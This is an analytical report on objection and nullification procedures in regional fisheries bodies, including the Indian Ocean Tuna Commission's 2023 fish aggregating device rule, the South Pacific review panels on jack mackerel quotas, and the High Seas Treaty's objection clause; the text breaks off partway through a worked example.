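The rough count in the table is based on the IOTC's history of objections, compiled in March 2026. The last row adds the objections by India, Oman and Somalia described above.

| Year of the measure | Measures with objections | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2019 | 7 | 7 |
| 2021 to 2025 | 7 | 26 |
| 2026 | 4 | at least 7 |

Eleven of the objections in the middle row concern a single 2023 rule on fish aggregating devices, and the rule failed as a result. Even without them, members have objected much more often since 2021 than before. India made eleven of the forty objections in the table, Somalia eight and Oman five. Richer states have objected too. Australia rejected two successive measures on skipjack tuna, and in 2025 South Korea joined India and Somalia in rejecting new skipjack catch limits. India and Somalia also objected that year to new limits on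 bigeye tuna.

The true number is somewhat higher, because the history leaves out at least some objections that members later withdrew, such as Indonesia's to the 2021 yellowfin plan. A notice from IOTC (2025) also shows that India objected to four measures in August 2025, but the history lists only three of them.

In NAFO, the European Community alone lodged about seven objections a year from 1985 to 1991, roughly as many as all IOTC members together lodged against the 2025 measures.

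A count of formal objections also misses proposals that fail or are withdrawn because members threaten to object. The 2023 campaign paper gives two examples from the IOTC. The European Union withdrew a proposal for high-seas inspections after China said it would object, and a proposal on skipjack failed mainly because some members had said they would object to any cuts. Neither threat appears in the IOTC's list, although each helped to stop a measure for all members.

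## What happens when many members object to the same measure?

Under the Whaling Convention, any number of governments can object to a measure and it still binds the rest. In five regional fisheries bodies, a measure loses its binding force for every member if enough of them object. This is called nullification, and it has happened once. In February 2023 the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission adopted limits on drifting fish aggregating devices by 16 votes to 7, with 1 abstention. By August, eleven of its thirty members had objected, and the limits lapsed for all thirty.

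### How nullification works

A single objection leaves the measure in force among the other members. If enough members object to nullify the measure, even those that never objected have no duties to each other under it. The IOTC's treaty lets them apply it anyway. Schatz argues that a binding agreement to do so would be a separate treaty, probably outside the commission's compliance procedures. He knows of no case in which members have made one.

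The table gives the thresholds and membership figures from Schatz's 2024 article. The last two columns are calculated, and the last column assumes every member votes and adoption requires a two-thirds majority.

| Body | Members | Threshold for nullification | Objections needed | Votes against needed to defeat a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean | 23 | More than a third | 8 | 8 |
| Indian Ocean tuna | 30 | More than a third | 11 | 11 |
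| Atlantic tunas | 52 | A majority | 27 | 18 |
| North-west Atlantic | 13 | A majority | 7 | 5 |
| North-east Atlantic | 6 | Three members | 3 | 3 |

Eritrea left the IOTC at the end of 2023, so ten objections would now be enough there.

The threshold of three objections in the north-east Atlantic dates from a 1959 treaty with fourteen signatories, when three objectors were about a fifth of the membership. At that time, a single objection could nullify a total allowable catch. The threshold stayed at three while the European Union took over the seats of several member states, so three objectors are now half the membership. A coastal state acting alone can also nullify a measure that applies in its waters by giving ninety days' notice. Schatz finds this less troubling because such a measure needs that state's consent in the first place.

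### The 2023 rule

Tuna gather under floating objects, so fishing companies release rafts fitted with satellite buoys. When a raft attracts a school, they send a purse seiner, a ship that surrounds fish with a large net. The method catches many young yellowfin and bigeye tuna, and lost rafts damage coral reefs and add to plastic waste.

The commission based Resolution 23/02 on a proposal for much stricter limits from eleven coastal states led by Indonesia. *On Management of Drifting Fish Aggregating Devices (DFADs)* (IOTC, 2023), the proposal, would have banned fishing on the devices for 72 days a year unless the members agreed on a different closure in 2024, and cut the number of buoys each ship could follow. None of the eleven sponsors had developed a purse seine fishery, according to a European industry group quoted by FiskerForum, so the limits would have mainly burdened other members.

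At Indonesia's request, the members voted by secret ballot in Mombasa. According to IOTC's *Report for the 6th Special Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2023), Kenya had been the lead sponsor but withdrew as the meeting opened. The proposal passed with 16 of 23 votes, excluding abstentions. This was the smallest possible two-thirds majority, so the proposal would have failed if one supporter had voted against it.

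Those sixteen votes came from just over half of the thirty members. Under the treaty, nullifying a measure takes objections from more than a third of all members, not just of those that vote. Eleven objections could therefore undo what sixteen members had adopted.

### A chain of objections

The Comoros objected first, and Oman had also objected by 23 February. IOTC members normally have 120 days to object, but the first objection gives all the others another 60 days. The Comoros' objection moved the deadline from 9 June to 8 August. Each objection also brought the rule closer to nullification. In its notice of Oman's objection, the secretariat told members that this was the second and that the rule would take effect unless more than a third of them objected (IOTC, 2023).

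As in whaling, the extra time lets members respond when a competitor exempts itself, so one objection can lead to others. Schatz notes that members that voted for the measure can end up objecting too.

In 2023, at least one member seems to have voted for a rule and later objected to it. Twenty-six members attended the meeting, including all eleven that later objected, and twenty-four cast valid ballots. Seven voted against the rule and one abstained. Even if those eight members and the two without valid ballots all objected later, they account for only ten of the eleven objectors, so at least one objector must have voted for the rule.

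Mauritius, Thailand and South Korea objected during the extra sixty days. The secretariat circulated Mauritius's objection on 24 July and the other two on 8 August, the last possible day (IOTC (2023)). Without the extension, there would have been at most eight objections and the rule would have bound at least twenty-two members, although those three might then have objected sooner. Yemen also objected, as did Somalia, one of the sponsors, but both withdrew before the deadline. Otherwise there would have been thirteen objections.

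A nullification clause gives members another reason to object. A state with no ships that a measure covers gains little from exempting itself, but its objection can help end the measure for everyone.

### Who objected

At least six of the eleven objectors had purse seiners in the Indian Ocean. The European Union's objection covered ships under the French, Spanish and Italian flags. The Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation group that campaigned against the objections, says Mauritius, Oman, Seychelles and Tanzania allow European-owned purse seiners to fly their flags. South Korea had two, according to a May 2023 statement for the company that runs them (Dongwon Industries FIP's *Indian Ocean tuna* (2023)).

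The others were the Comoros, France on behalf of its overseas territories, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. Schatz says nullification succeeded only with the support of members whose fleets the rule would not have affected. He does not name them, but they were probably among these five.

A member without a fleet may still have an interest in the catch. The industry group Europêche (2023) warned that canneries in Seychelles and Mauritius might not survive the rule, because they depend on fish from purse seiners. Thailand may have been thinking of its own tuna processors. The delegation from Seychelles included a representative of Thai Union, a Thai seafood company.

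The objectors also complained about how the commission had adopted the rule. According to Europêche, only delegates in the room could vote in the secret ballot, which excluded Oman because it attended by video. The European Union argued that members should exhaust every effort to reach consensus. European industry representatives added that no scientific advice supported the proposal. The text gives this complaint some support, because in it the commission asked the Scientific Committee to advise on a closure by the end of 2023 but set a 72-day closure as the default if the committee lacked the data.

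Some of the sponsors were in a weak position to complain about the objections, because India, Indonesia, Madagascar and Somalia had all objected to the 2021 yellowfin plan, which would have limited their own catches.

### The 2024 replacement

After the nullification, a rule from 2019 remained in force, limiting each ship to 300 buoys. In May 2023, while objections were still arriving, the members adopted a resolution on a voluntary closure and a recommendation to cooperate better in making decisions. The European Union and South Korea also proposed a new measure to repair what they called a "fracture" in the commission (IOTC's *On Management of Drifting Fish Aggregating Devices (DFADs)* (2023)), but the members did not agree on a replacement that year.

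Members reached a compromise a year later in Bangkok. IOTC's draft *On Management of Drifting Fish Aggregating Devices (FADs)* (2024) lists South Africa, South Korea, the European Union, Indonesia and the Maldives, a group that included both supporters and opponents of the 2023 rule. The table compares the 2023 proposal with Resolution 24/02, the measure the members adopted under the same title as the draft.

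| | 2023 rule | 2024 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Buoys a ship may follow | 250 from 2024, 200 from 2026 | 250 from 2026, 225 from 2028 |
| Buoys a ship may acquire each year | 300 | 400 from 2026 |
| Yearly closure | 72 days by default | None |
| Supply vessels, which help to deploy and tend the devices | One per flag state from July 2024 | Three for at least 12 purse seiners from 2026, and for at least 15 from 2029 |
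| Fully biodegradable devices, apart from the buoys | From 2027 | From 2029 |
| Register of devices or their buoys | From 2024 | From 2026 |
| Concessions | Closure applies to small island states only on the high seas | Higher buoy limits for small island states and for members with one or two purse seiners |

The replacement is weaker on almost every point and took effect a year later, on 1 January 2025. It also provides that members should not review most of its terms before 2028. But only Oman objected to it, so it binds the European Union, Seychelles and the other members that had rejected the earlier rule. As of March 2026, Oman was still under the 2019 rule.

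The weaker measure was probably better for the tuna than the 2023 rule would have been with those fleets exempt. But the improvement can't be attributed to nullification, because the main fleets had already opted out and the sponsors would have needed a compromise even if the 2023 rule had stayed in force for everyone else.

### Could the 2023 rule have come back?

The campaign groups Blue Marine Foundation and BLOOM challenged the European Union's objection as a breach of EU law. Blue Marine argued that if the objection was unlawful, the total would fall below the threshold. The margin was thin, since ten objections would have been exactly a third.

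Schatz argues that once objections have nullified a measure, withdrawing them cannot revive it. The treaty for the north-east Atlantic expressly bars members from withdrawing objections that have nullified a measure. The IOTC's treaty does not address the question, but Schatz points out that if withdrawals could revive measures, one member could bind all the non-objectors, perhaps years later, by withdrawing a single objection. This argument is persuasive for withdrawals, but an objection that was invalid from the start is a harder case. It is doubtful, though, that a breach of the European Union's internal law would make its objection invalid under the IOTC's treaty.

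The IOTC seems to have been unsure whether the 2023 rule had lapsed permanently. Its secretariat still listed the eleven objections as current in March 2026, and the 2024 measure expressly replaces the 2023 rule, which would be unnecessary if it had.

### Do the clauses make sense?

Schatz found little record of why governments created these clauses, so he reconstructs three possible reasons.

The first is that a measure may be useless, or even harmful, if many members are exempt. Schatz replies that this usually depends on which members object, not on how many. In 2023 the objections of the states with purse seiners would by themselves have removed most of the rule's practical effect, but they were too few to trigger the clause. In 1995 the European Community claimed 69 per cent of the Greenland halibut catch in the north-west Atlantic, yet its objection counted as only one towards the majority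 needed for nullification.

A threshold based on shares of the regulated activity would deal with this problem. The IOTC's 2026 yellowfin measure has one, set at 15 per cent of the total allowable catch. A state with a large enough share could then bring down a measure on its own, but a group of members with no share in the activity could not.

Nullification may also protect members that failed to object in time and would otherwise have to compete with exempt fleets. Extra time to object protects them better, as Schatz says, because each member can decide whether it still wants to be bound. In 2023 there were few such members to protect, because eleven of the nineteen that had not objected had sponsored the rule and had no purse seine fishery.

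The remaining reason is that a measure should have a minimum level of support. Schatz thinks that cancelling a measure should ideally take as many members as adopting one, and should never take fewer than would have been needed to defeat the proposal. The IOTC's clause meets only the second standard. If all thirty members had voted in Mombasa and the eleven objectors had voted against the rule, it would have received at most nineteen votes, one short of two thirds. The clause can therefore be defended as a check on decisions made at poorly attended meetings, though that defence is weaker when the objectors voted for the measure.

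Schatz wants to abolish both nullification clauses and unrestricted objections. He argues that a minority should not be able to cancel a decision the commission adopted under its own rules. If objections have made a measure pointless, members can repeal it by an ordinary vote, or amend only the part that prompted the objections. He prefers to let expert panels review disputed measures, and nullification would undermine their work. In the north-west Atlantic, for example, a panel might advise a member to withdraw its objection after nullification had made withdrawal meaningless.

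His article grew out of a legal opinion for the Sustainable Fisheries and Communities Trust, which had an adviser on the delegation of Madagascar, one of the rule's sponsors. He discloses the funding, and his arguments do not depend on the merits of the 2023 rule. But he may understate how hard repeal is, since it would normally take another two-thirds vote. Just over a third of those voting could therefore keep a measure in force after the main fleets had opted out. An IOTC member that had missed the deadline to object would then have to comply or leave the commission.

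## Can an objecting state be made to give reasons and face review?

An objecting state can be made to give reasons and face review. In the South Pacific, a state that objects to a fishing rule must base its objection on one of two permitted grounds, adopt a substitute rule, and defend the objection and the substitute before a panel of experts. Members have objected three times since 2013. Panels twice found that a rule discriminated against Russia, but no objector obtained the full catch it claimed. Other fisheries treaties impose some of the same conditions. Under a new agreement on high-seas biodiversity, objections also expire unless the objector renews them.

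### Article 17 step by step

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) manages fishing on the high seas between Australia and South America. Governments began negotiating its treaty in 2006. In the same year, a conference reviewing the UN Fish Stocks Agreement urged fisheries bodies to stop members that opt out from undermining conservation. The treaty dates from 2009 and took effect in August 2012. Its Article 17 and Annex II set out this procedure:

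1. The commission first seeks consensus. If the chairperson decides that all efforts have failed, a three-quarters majority can adopt a measure.
2. A member has 60 days from notification to object. It can object to part of a measure, and the rest still binds it.
3. The member must explain its grounds in detail. Only two are admissible: that the measure "unjustifiably discriminates in form or in fact" against it, or that the measure conflicts with the SPRFMO treaty, the law of the sea convention or the Fish Stocks Agreement.
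4. At the same time, it must adopt an equivalent measure, a substitute rule that has the same effect as the rejected one and starts on the same date.
5. Every objection goes to a review panel. The objector appoints one member, the commission's chairperson appoints another, and the two sides agree on a third, who chairs. If several states object on the same grounds, a single panel of five hears them together.
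6. Other members can submit arguments. The panel must report within 45 days.

The panel decides whether the grounds are justified and whether the substitute is equivalent. The consequences depend on both answers.

| Finding on the measure | Finding on the substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminates unjustifiably | Equivalent | The substitute binds the objector in place of the measure |
| Discriminates unjustifiably | Not equivalent, or equivalent only with changes | The panel recommends changes or a different substitute, which the objector must adopt unless it starts dispute settlement |
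| Conflicts with the treaty or other relevant law | Either | The commission holds an extraordinary meeting to reconsider the measure |
| Neither ground justified | Equivalent | The substitute stands |
| Neither ground justified | Not equivalent | The measure binds the objector unless it starts dispute settlement |

The last row differs most from the Whaling Convention, which lets an objector stay exempt for as long as it likes, however weak its reasons. In the South Pacific, a state that objects gets a hearing, and if it loses, the measure can still bind it.

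### Three objections about one fish

All three objections concerned shares of the Chilean jack mackerel catch. The fish lives on the high seas and in the waters of Chile, Peru and Ecuador. The last row of the table is calculated from the dates in the panels' reports.

| | Russia, 2013 | Ecuador, 2018 | Russia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota under the measure (tonnes) | 0 | 1,377 | 32,649 |
| Quota the objector claimed | 19,944 | 6,500 | 35,452 |
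| Unjustifiable discrimination? | Yes | No | Yes, in procedure |
| Conflict with the treaty or other law? | No | No | No |
| Substitute equivalent? | No | No | Yes, with a lower cap |
| Outcome | Only what others left uncaught | 1,377 | 33,974 |
| Days from objection to report | 77 | 69 | 82 |

### Russia in 2013

The stock had collapsed by the time the commission first met in early 2013. Two years earlier, the chair of the preparatory talks had put the spawning stock at 3 per cent of its unfished level. The commission limited the year's catch on the high seas and in Chilean waters to 360,000 tonnes. It divided this among members broadly in proportion to their 2010 catches, but gave Russia nothing.

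Russia had reported a catch of 41,315 tonnes for 2010, all from one ship, the Lafayette. French inspectors who boarded it in January 2010 found no fishing gear and later described it as a former oil tanker converted to process fish. Peru's records showed that four Peruvian ships had transferred 31,275 tonnes to the Lafayette that year, so Russia seemed to be counting fish that Peru had already reported. The other members disregarded Russia's figure. Russia objected, used the same figure to work out that it deserved 5.54 per cent of the total, and set its own limit at 19,944 tonnes.

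The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013) concluded that leaving Russia with no quota was unjustifiable discrimination. Russia had a long history in the fishery, and nobody had given a convincing reason for giving it nothing while others enjoyed a possible windfall. The panel accepted that the commission had not planned this result, which followed from two separate decisions, to use 2010 as the base year and to disregard the Lafayette. The panel did not endorse the Lafayette's catch, and said it could not determine the source of the fish that had not come from Peruvian ships.

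The panel then rejected Russia's substitute, a promise to stop fishing once the total catch reached 360,000 tonnes. The promise largely protected the stock but not the other fleets, because any fish that Russia caught early in the season could come out of what others were entitled to catch later. The panel recommended that Russia fish only after the reported data showed that the total was unlikely to reach 360,000 tonnes, and stop if the total reached that limit. SPRFMO's *2013 Objection by the Russian Federation* lists among the case documents a separate opinion by Valeria Carvajal, the panel member whom the commission's chairperson had appointed.

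### Ecuador in 2018

Ecuador wanted to start a high seas fishery but had no past catches there to support a claim. It said a single ship needed 6,500 tonnes a year to be viable. An earthquake in 2016 had kept its delegates away from the 2017 meeting, where the other members fixed each state's percentage of the catch until 2021. According to UiT (2018), a commentary from the Arctic University of Norway, Ecuador relied on its status as a developing country and argued that its quota was too small to develop a fishery.

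Ecuador also told the panel that its quota would take roughly 25 years to reach 6,500 tonnes if the total limit kept growing by about 17 per cent a year, but at that rate it would take about ten years.

The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) rejected both of Ecuador's grounds for objecting. The treaty lists ten criteria for dividing a catch but does not rank them, so the panel gave the commission wide discretion and required compelling evidence that the commission had exceeded it. Ecuador said the commission had counted only past catches, but Ecuador had received a quota in 2015 without any past catches on the high seas, so the commission must have considered something else. The panel also found no procedural discrimination, because members had considered Ecuador's requests even though they arrived late. It added that a tiny quota might become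 discriminatory if it stayed that small for long enough.

Ecuador proposed to take its extra fish from what it called a reserve of 58,418 tonnes, the difference between the limit for the whole stock (576,000 tonnes) and the limit for the area that the measure covered (517,582 tonnes). The panel explained that members had set this amount aside for catches in Peruvian and Ecuadorian waters. The substitute was not equivalent because, if Ecuador used some of this amount on the high seas, the total catch could exceed the limit for the stock.

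Ecuador lost on every point, but the panel suggested ways to help it. For example, members with very small quotas could have first refusal when other members transfer theirs.

### Russia in 2023

By 2023 the stock had recovered, and the commission raised the limit for the whole stock by 20 per cent to 1,080,000 tonnes. It also gave Chile a larger share of it and made room for three new entrants, Belize, the Cook Islands and Panama. Every other member's share shrank by about 7.9 per cent. Russia's fell from 3.2825 to 3.0230 per cent of the limit, although its quota rose from 29,543 to 32,649 tonnes. The new shares were to last ten years, and the measure passed by thirteen votes to three, with China, Peru and Russia against.

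Russia objected, kept its old percentage and set itself a limit of 35,452 tonnes. It argued that the commission could not cut its share without its consent. The SPRFMO Review Panel disagreed in its *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023), because that would mean no share could ever change by majority vote. The panel also found no proof that the size of the cut was discriminatory, since the same reduction applied to others.

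Russia also complained that the commission had cut its share twice, from 3.6829 to 3.2825 per cent in 2017 and again in 2023. The first cut did not happen; Russia had compared its 2016 share of the limit for the area under the measure with its 2017 share of the limit for the whole stock. Its 2016 quota of 15,100 tonnes was 3.68 per cent of the area limit and 3.28 per cent of the whole-stock limit.

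Russia won on procedure. Members had negotiated for only five days over percentages meant to last ten years, and the panel knew of no preparatory consultations. Of the six members that had caught significant amounts of jack mackerel since 2017, three voted against the measure. The ten other members that voted all supported it, and they either had no quota or had transferred theirs instead of fishing. The panel concluded that the negotiators had paid too little attention to the concerns of Russia and members in a similar position, and that this was unjustifiable procedural discrimination.

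This seems a lower bar than the 2018 panel set. That panel had said that procedural discrimination would require, for example, treating Ecuador clearly differently from members in a similar position. In 2023 the hurried talks affected every member whose percentage fell, including the European Union and South Korea, which fished actively and voted in favour. Russia could reasonably complain about a rushed decision, but it is less obvious that the rush discriminated against Russia in particular.

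China had objected too, on 20 April, and helped to appoint a five-member panel. It withdrew on 2 June, before written arguments were due, and the panel shrank to three members. China still had to pay its share of the costs up to that date. It had transferred 45,000 tonnes of its quota in 2022 and caught none of the rest, so a larger quota might mainly have given it more to transfer.

The panel set Russia's cap by adding 15 per cent to its 2022 quota:

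29,543 × 1.15 = 33,974 tonnes

The 15 per cent came from the commission's usual ceiling on yearly increases in the total limit, which members had exceeded that year. But that ceiling was designed for the total catch and does not determine how members should divide it. The result also looks much like a compromise, because it is within 80 tonnes of the midpoint between the commission's figure and Russia's. Russia gained 1,325 tonnes, a little under half of the extra tonnage it had claimed.

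### Why a larger share is hardly ever equivalent

Suppose a commission sets a total allowable catch and divides all of it among its members. If one member objects and takes an extra 1,000 tonnes, the total catch will exceed the limit unless the others catch 1,000 tonnes less, and the objector has no power to reduce their quotas. Its substitute measure therefore either weakens the protection of the stock or takes fish from members that accepted the commission's measure.

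New Zealand made this argument in 2013 and concluded that no quota for Russia could be equivalent to the original measure. On that view, a member could object to its share but could never validly substitute a larger one. The SPRFMO Review Panel replied that the objection procedure also applies to decisions on shares, and looked for a substitute that would give Russia some benefit. Its solution was to let Russia fish only what others left uncaught, which respected both the total and the other quotas. But this gave Russia no assured catch, which makes it hard for a company to plan a voyage to the South Pacific.

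In 2023 the SPRFMO Review Panel accepted a small risk of exceeding the total catch limit, reasoning that Russia had often left part of its quota unused. It also held that the total limit still bound Russia. If the catch approached that limit, the Russian authorities would have to act.

This solution works only if few members object. Nine members' percentages fell in 2023. If each had objected and received its 2022 quota plus 15 per cent, the quotas would have exceeded the limit for the area the measure covers by about 10,600 tonnes, or 1 per cent. If each had kept its old percentage, as Russia wanted, the excess would have been about 22,500 tonnes. These amounts are modest because Chile held most of the quota and the total had just grown. When a commission has to cut the total, the same approach could undo much of the cut.

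Sending an unfair division back to the members may be better, because they can change all the shares together. The SPRFMO Review Panel suggested in 2018 that a panel could recommend an extraordinary meeting for this purpose, although Annex II does not expressly provide for this when a panel finds discrimination.

Equivalent measures make more sense for rules about how to fish. A member that rejects a closed season, for instance, might protect the stock just as well by sending out fewer boats all year, without taking anything from other members.

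### Did the objectors comply?

Russia wrote to the commission in August 2013, about a month after the first panel's report, to confirm that it accepted the panel's terms (*Russian Federation accepts Recommendations*, a notice on SPRFMO's website, 2013). Members reported a total catch of 353,123 tonnes that year, just under the limit. In 2014 the commission gave Russia a quota of 13,445 tonnes, so the objection probably helped Russia return to the fishery, even though the immediate remedy was worth little.

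Ecuador had nothing to give up. According to SPRFMO's *Memorandum to assist the 2023 Review Panel* (2023), it had transferred its 2018 quota to Chile shortly before it objected, and it caught no jack mackerel on the high seas that year. Ecuador later gained through negotiation much of what it had failed to win from the panel. In 2020 it agreed to apply the measure in its own waters, and the commission raised its share from 0.2391% to 1.2638%. The increase came from the amount set aside for catches outside the area under the measure, which Ecuador had also wanted to draw on in 2018. Ecuador did not use the increase to build a large fishery. In 2022 it transferred nearly all of its 11,374 tonnes and caught five tonnes.

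It is harder to tell whether Russia kept to its cap in 2023. Russia caught 27,043 tonnes in 2022, so it would have had to catch about a quarter more to exceed the cap of 33,974 tonnes. The panel's cap covered only one year, and Russia stayed in the organisation. VNIRO (2026), Russia's fisheries research institute, reported in March that Russian delegates had attended the latest meeting and that Russia's quota for 2026 had risen by 7.9 per cent after an increase in the total quota.

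### Does review deter objections?

Requiring states to give reasons and face review may deter objections. SPRFMO's official list, *Article 17*, contains only the three objections described above. Members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, who don't have to give reasons, have lodged at least forty against measures adopted since 2013. An objector in SPRFMO has to publish its reasons, answer other members at a hearing and pay part of the costs. It may also end up bound by the measure, so a government with a weak case has little to gain from objecting.

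But SPRFMO also has fewer members, seventeen in 2023 against about thirty in the Indian Ocean body. Those members were easier to satisfy because the stock was recovering and most quotas grew from year to year. The procedure would face a harder test if the stock were shrinking.

Counting objections also misses states like Peru, which voted against the jack mackerel measures of 2020, 2022 and 2023 but never objected. Peru has not agreed to apply the measures in its own waters, so it can fish there without objecting, and no objection procedure can restrict that fishing. The total catch exceeded the limit for the whole stock in each year from 2019 to 2022, and some members blamed Peru. In 2022 the catch was 959,028 tonnes against a limit of 900,000, although fleets in the area covered by the measure stayed within their own limit.

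Russia received less than it claimed both times it succeeded, so its successes do not show that the procedure is too generous. Panels can acknowledge a grievance without granting the remedy the objector wants. However, the 2023 finding may encourage other outvoted members to complain about hurried negotiations.

The procedure has also never dealt with an objection from a state whose share of the catch is so large that a measure achieves little without it. In the jack mackerel fishery, that state is Chile, which took about 77 per cent of the catch between 2017 and 2022. Russia's additional 1,325 tonnes hardly mattered to the stock. If Chile objected and refused to follow a panel's recommendations, the other members would have to rely on dispute settlement or political pressure while most of the fishing continued.

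### Three other models

NAFO, the north-west Atlantic body, reformed its procedure after the disputes of the 1980s and 1990s. Members adopted the new text in 2007, but it took effect only in May 2017. An objector must now say whether it considers the measure discriminatory or inconsistent with the treaty, and describe the alternative measures it has taken or intends to take. These need only be consistent with the treaty's objectives, which is a looser test than equivalence to the original measure. A panel reviews the objection only if the objector asks for one or, failing that, the other members vote to convene one. A majority that wants to avoid a quarrel can therefore let a poor explanation pass.

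The North Pacific Fisheries Commission, whose treaty took effect in 2015, has nearly the same requirements as SPRFMO. It allows the same two kinds of grounds, and the objector must adopt an equivalent measure. The main difference is that if another member asks for a review, the commission itself meets to consider the objection, with advice from outside experts. Members can negotiate a new measure at that meeting, but the objector has to persuade many of the same governments that outvoted it.

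The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages tuna, does not allow objections. A member that voted against a measure, or was absent, has 30 days to ask a panel to review it, again on grounds of discrimination or inconsistency with the treaty or the law of the sea. No member has to apply the measure until the panel reports. If the panel upholds the measure, it binds every member, including the one that complained. If the panel recommends changes, the commission must amend the measure accordingly or revoke it.

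| Body | Who can start a review? | Who judges? | What applies to the complaining member meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Pacific | Nobody needs to, because it is automatic | Independent panel | Its own equivalent measure |
| North-west Atlantic | The objector, or the other members by vote | Independent panel | Its own alternative measures |
| North Pacific | Any other member | The commission, with outside advisers | Its own equivalent measure |
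| Western and central Pacific | A member that was outvoted or absent | Independent panel | Nothing from the new measure, which is suspended for all members |

The western Pacific model is the strictest of the four because no member can end up with an exemption of its own. It has two drawbacks. One dissatisfied member can delay a measure for everybody, which could matter in a short fishing season. Governments also accepted these terms only on the condition that decisions on dividing the catch require consensus. A dispute like those over jack mackerel could not reach a panel there, because any member could have blocked the decision.

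### Duties that an objection does not remove

An objection frees a state from one measure, but not from its other treaties. For fisheries the most important is the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which governments adopted in August 1995, a few months after the halibut dispute. The agreement does not cover whales, so it adds nothing to Norway's duties as a whaling state. A party that objects to a fishing measure must still do the following:

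- It must manage the stock for long-term sustainability, use the best scientific evidence available and be more cautious when information is uncertain (Articles 5 and 6).
- It must cooperate with other states, directly or through the regional fisheries body (Article 8).
- It must license and control its ships on the high seas and ensure that they do not undermine the effectiveness of regional measures (Article 18).
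- It must act in good faith and not abuse its rights (Article 34).

Read literally, the duty in Article 18 could leave an objector almost unable to use its exemption on the high seas, because a catch above an agreed limit undermines that limit whether or not the flag state has objected. But a state can reply that the treaty creating the fisheries body gives it a right to object, and that this right would mean little if its ships had to respect the measure anyway. The more reasonable view is that an objector may depart from the measure but must replace it with serious limits of its own. Article 17 of the South Pacific treaty makes this a specific obligation.

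These duties matter most where the objection procedure imposes no conditions. India's objections in the Indian Ocean leave it without a catch limit for yellowfin tuna, but as a party to the Fish Stocks Agreement it must still manage its part of the fishery with caution, although the agreement does not specify a tonnage. Another party could take the matter to compulsory dispute settlement, but it would have to prove that India's management was inadequate, which is much harder than showing that a catch exceeded a quota. India, like Japan with its whaling, also need not accept such proceedings over its own zone, where its small boats mostly work.

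### Objections that expire

The newest objection clause is in the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, often called the High Seas Treaty. Governments adopted it in June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026, after the sixtieth ratification in September 2025. Its members can create protected areas on the high seas and adopt other rules for particular areas. If a two-thirds majority agrees that further efforts to reach consensus are pointless, members can decide by a three-quarters majority.

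Article 23 gives each party 120 days to object to such a decision. The objector must give its reasons in writing and rely on at least one of three grounds: the decision conflicts with the agreement or with the party's rights and duties under the law of the sea, the decision discriminates unjustifiably, or the party cannot practicably comply at the time despite all reasonable efforts. The first two grounds resemble those in the South Pacific.

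The objector must also adopt measures equivalent in effect, but only "to the extent practicable". It must not undermine the decision unless its actions are essential to exercising its rights and duties under the law of the sea. It must report regularly to the other parties on how it is meeting these obligations.

An objection lapses after three years unless the objector renews it and explains its grounds again. If it lapses, the decision binds that party after another 120 days. Under a rule like this, Norway would have had to renew its 1982 objection to the whaling moratorium fourteen times by now. A determined government can renew easily, but the rule makes each new government take responsibility for the exemption, and objections that nobody cares enough to defend expire.

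Unlike the South Pacific procedure, Article 23 does not send objections to a panel, which is an important weakness. Other parties can criticise an objector's reports or start dispute settlement, but no body automatically decides whether the objector's reasons are good or its substitute is equivalent. A state could also object on the ground of impracticability simply because it finds a decision expensive.

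Governments have probably not used the clause yet. A proposal for a protected area has to go through consultation and scientific review before the parties can vote on it, and the agreement has been in force for less than a year.

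## Do objection procedures weaken treaties or make strong rules possible?

Objection procedures do both. They let a majority adopt a strict measure that a single opponent could have blocked under consensus, but they also let the states with the most at stake ignore that measure. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what those states would have done without the procedure, and there is little evidence on that. In whaling, the steepest fall in catches came from countries that had objected to the moratorium, so the wording of the clause probably mattered less than pressure from other states.

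### The case against

Lodge and colleagues argued in Chatham House's *Recommended Best Practices for Regional Fisheries Management Organizations* (2007) that a well-run fisheries body should not let an objector replace the majority's decision with its own. According to Schatz, most scholars and most of the panels that review the performance of fisheries bodies agree that unrestricted objections undermine decision-making.

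Guggisberg, a specialist in fisheries law, writes that even a well-designed measure may fail to protect a stock if some members opt out. She says members of the north-east Atlantic fisheries commission and the Atlantic tuna commission have regularly done so, often over the total allowable catch. She prefers the South Pacific model, under which members can object only on limited grounds and every objection is automatically reviewed.

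Schiffman (2006), in *The Role of Reservations and Vetoes in Marine Conservation Agreements*, compiled the record of objections under several treaties. He found that countries that traditionally consumed or traded a resource were the most likely to exempt themselves from rules on it. If so, an objection clause does the most damage where a measure most needs support. He also found that members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission had hardly used their right to object, but they have since lodged at least forty objections. A clause that seems harmless for years may therefore do damage later.

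Objection procedures may also discourage states that want to cooperate. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer explains that these states have less reason to invest in complying with a treaty if they expect others to use its flexible clauses to avoid their duties.

### The case for

Defenders of objection clauses argue that without them, some states would stay out, insist on consensus or leave. Helfer compares flexible clauses to insurance policies. A government that can limit its losses if a treaty turns out badly is more likely to join, and may accept deeper commitments. Without such a clause, governments may break the rules if complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

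Research on treaty design gives this argument some support. Helfer reviews a 2001 article by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, who predicted that treaties would be more flexible when the future is more uncertain, when states disagree more about how to divide the gains, and when more states take part. Catch limits often meet all three conditions, because scientists revise their estimates, a larger catch for one fleet leaves less for the others, and many states may share a stock.

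But much of this research concerns escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend a duty after an unexpected shock. An objection procedure gives little protection against shocks. Under the Whaling Convention, a government must object within months of the vote, before it knows how the measure will work, and its exemption can then last indefinitely. An objection procedure does address uncertainty about what future majorities will decide. A government that joined in 1946 could not know that the commission would later set every commercial catch limit at zero.

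The claim that states would stay out has also become weaker for fisheries. Schatz notes that parties to the UN Fish Stocks Agreement may fish for the stocks a fisheries body manages only if they join that body or agree to apply its measures. The claim still applies to states outside that agreement and to subjects with no such agreement.

### An example with ten states

Suppose ten states catch 100 units of fish a year. Two large states take 35 units each, and eight small ones share the other 30. The small states propose to halve every state's catch. If the commission requires a three-quarters majority, their eight votes are just enough to pass the cut.

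| Response of the two large states | Their catch | Catch of the other eight | Units saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| They comply | 35 | 15 | 50 |
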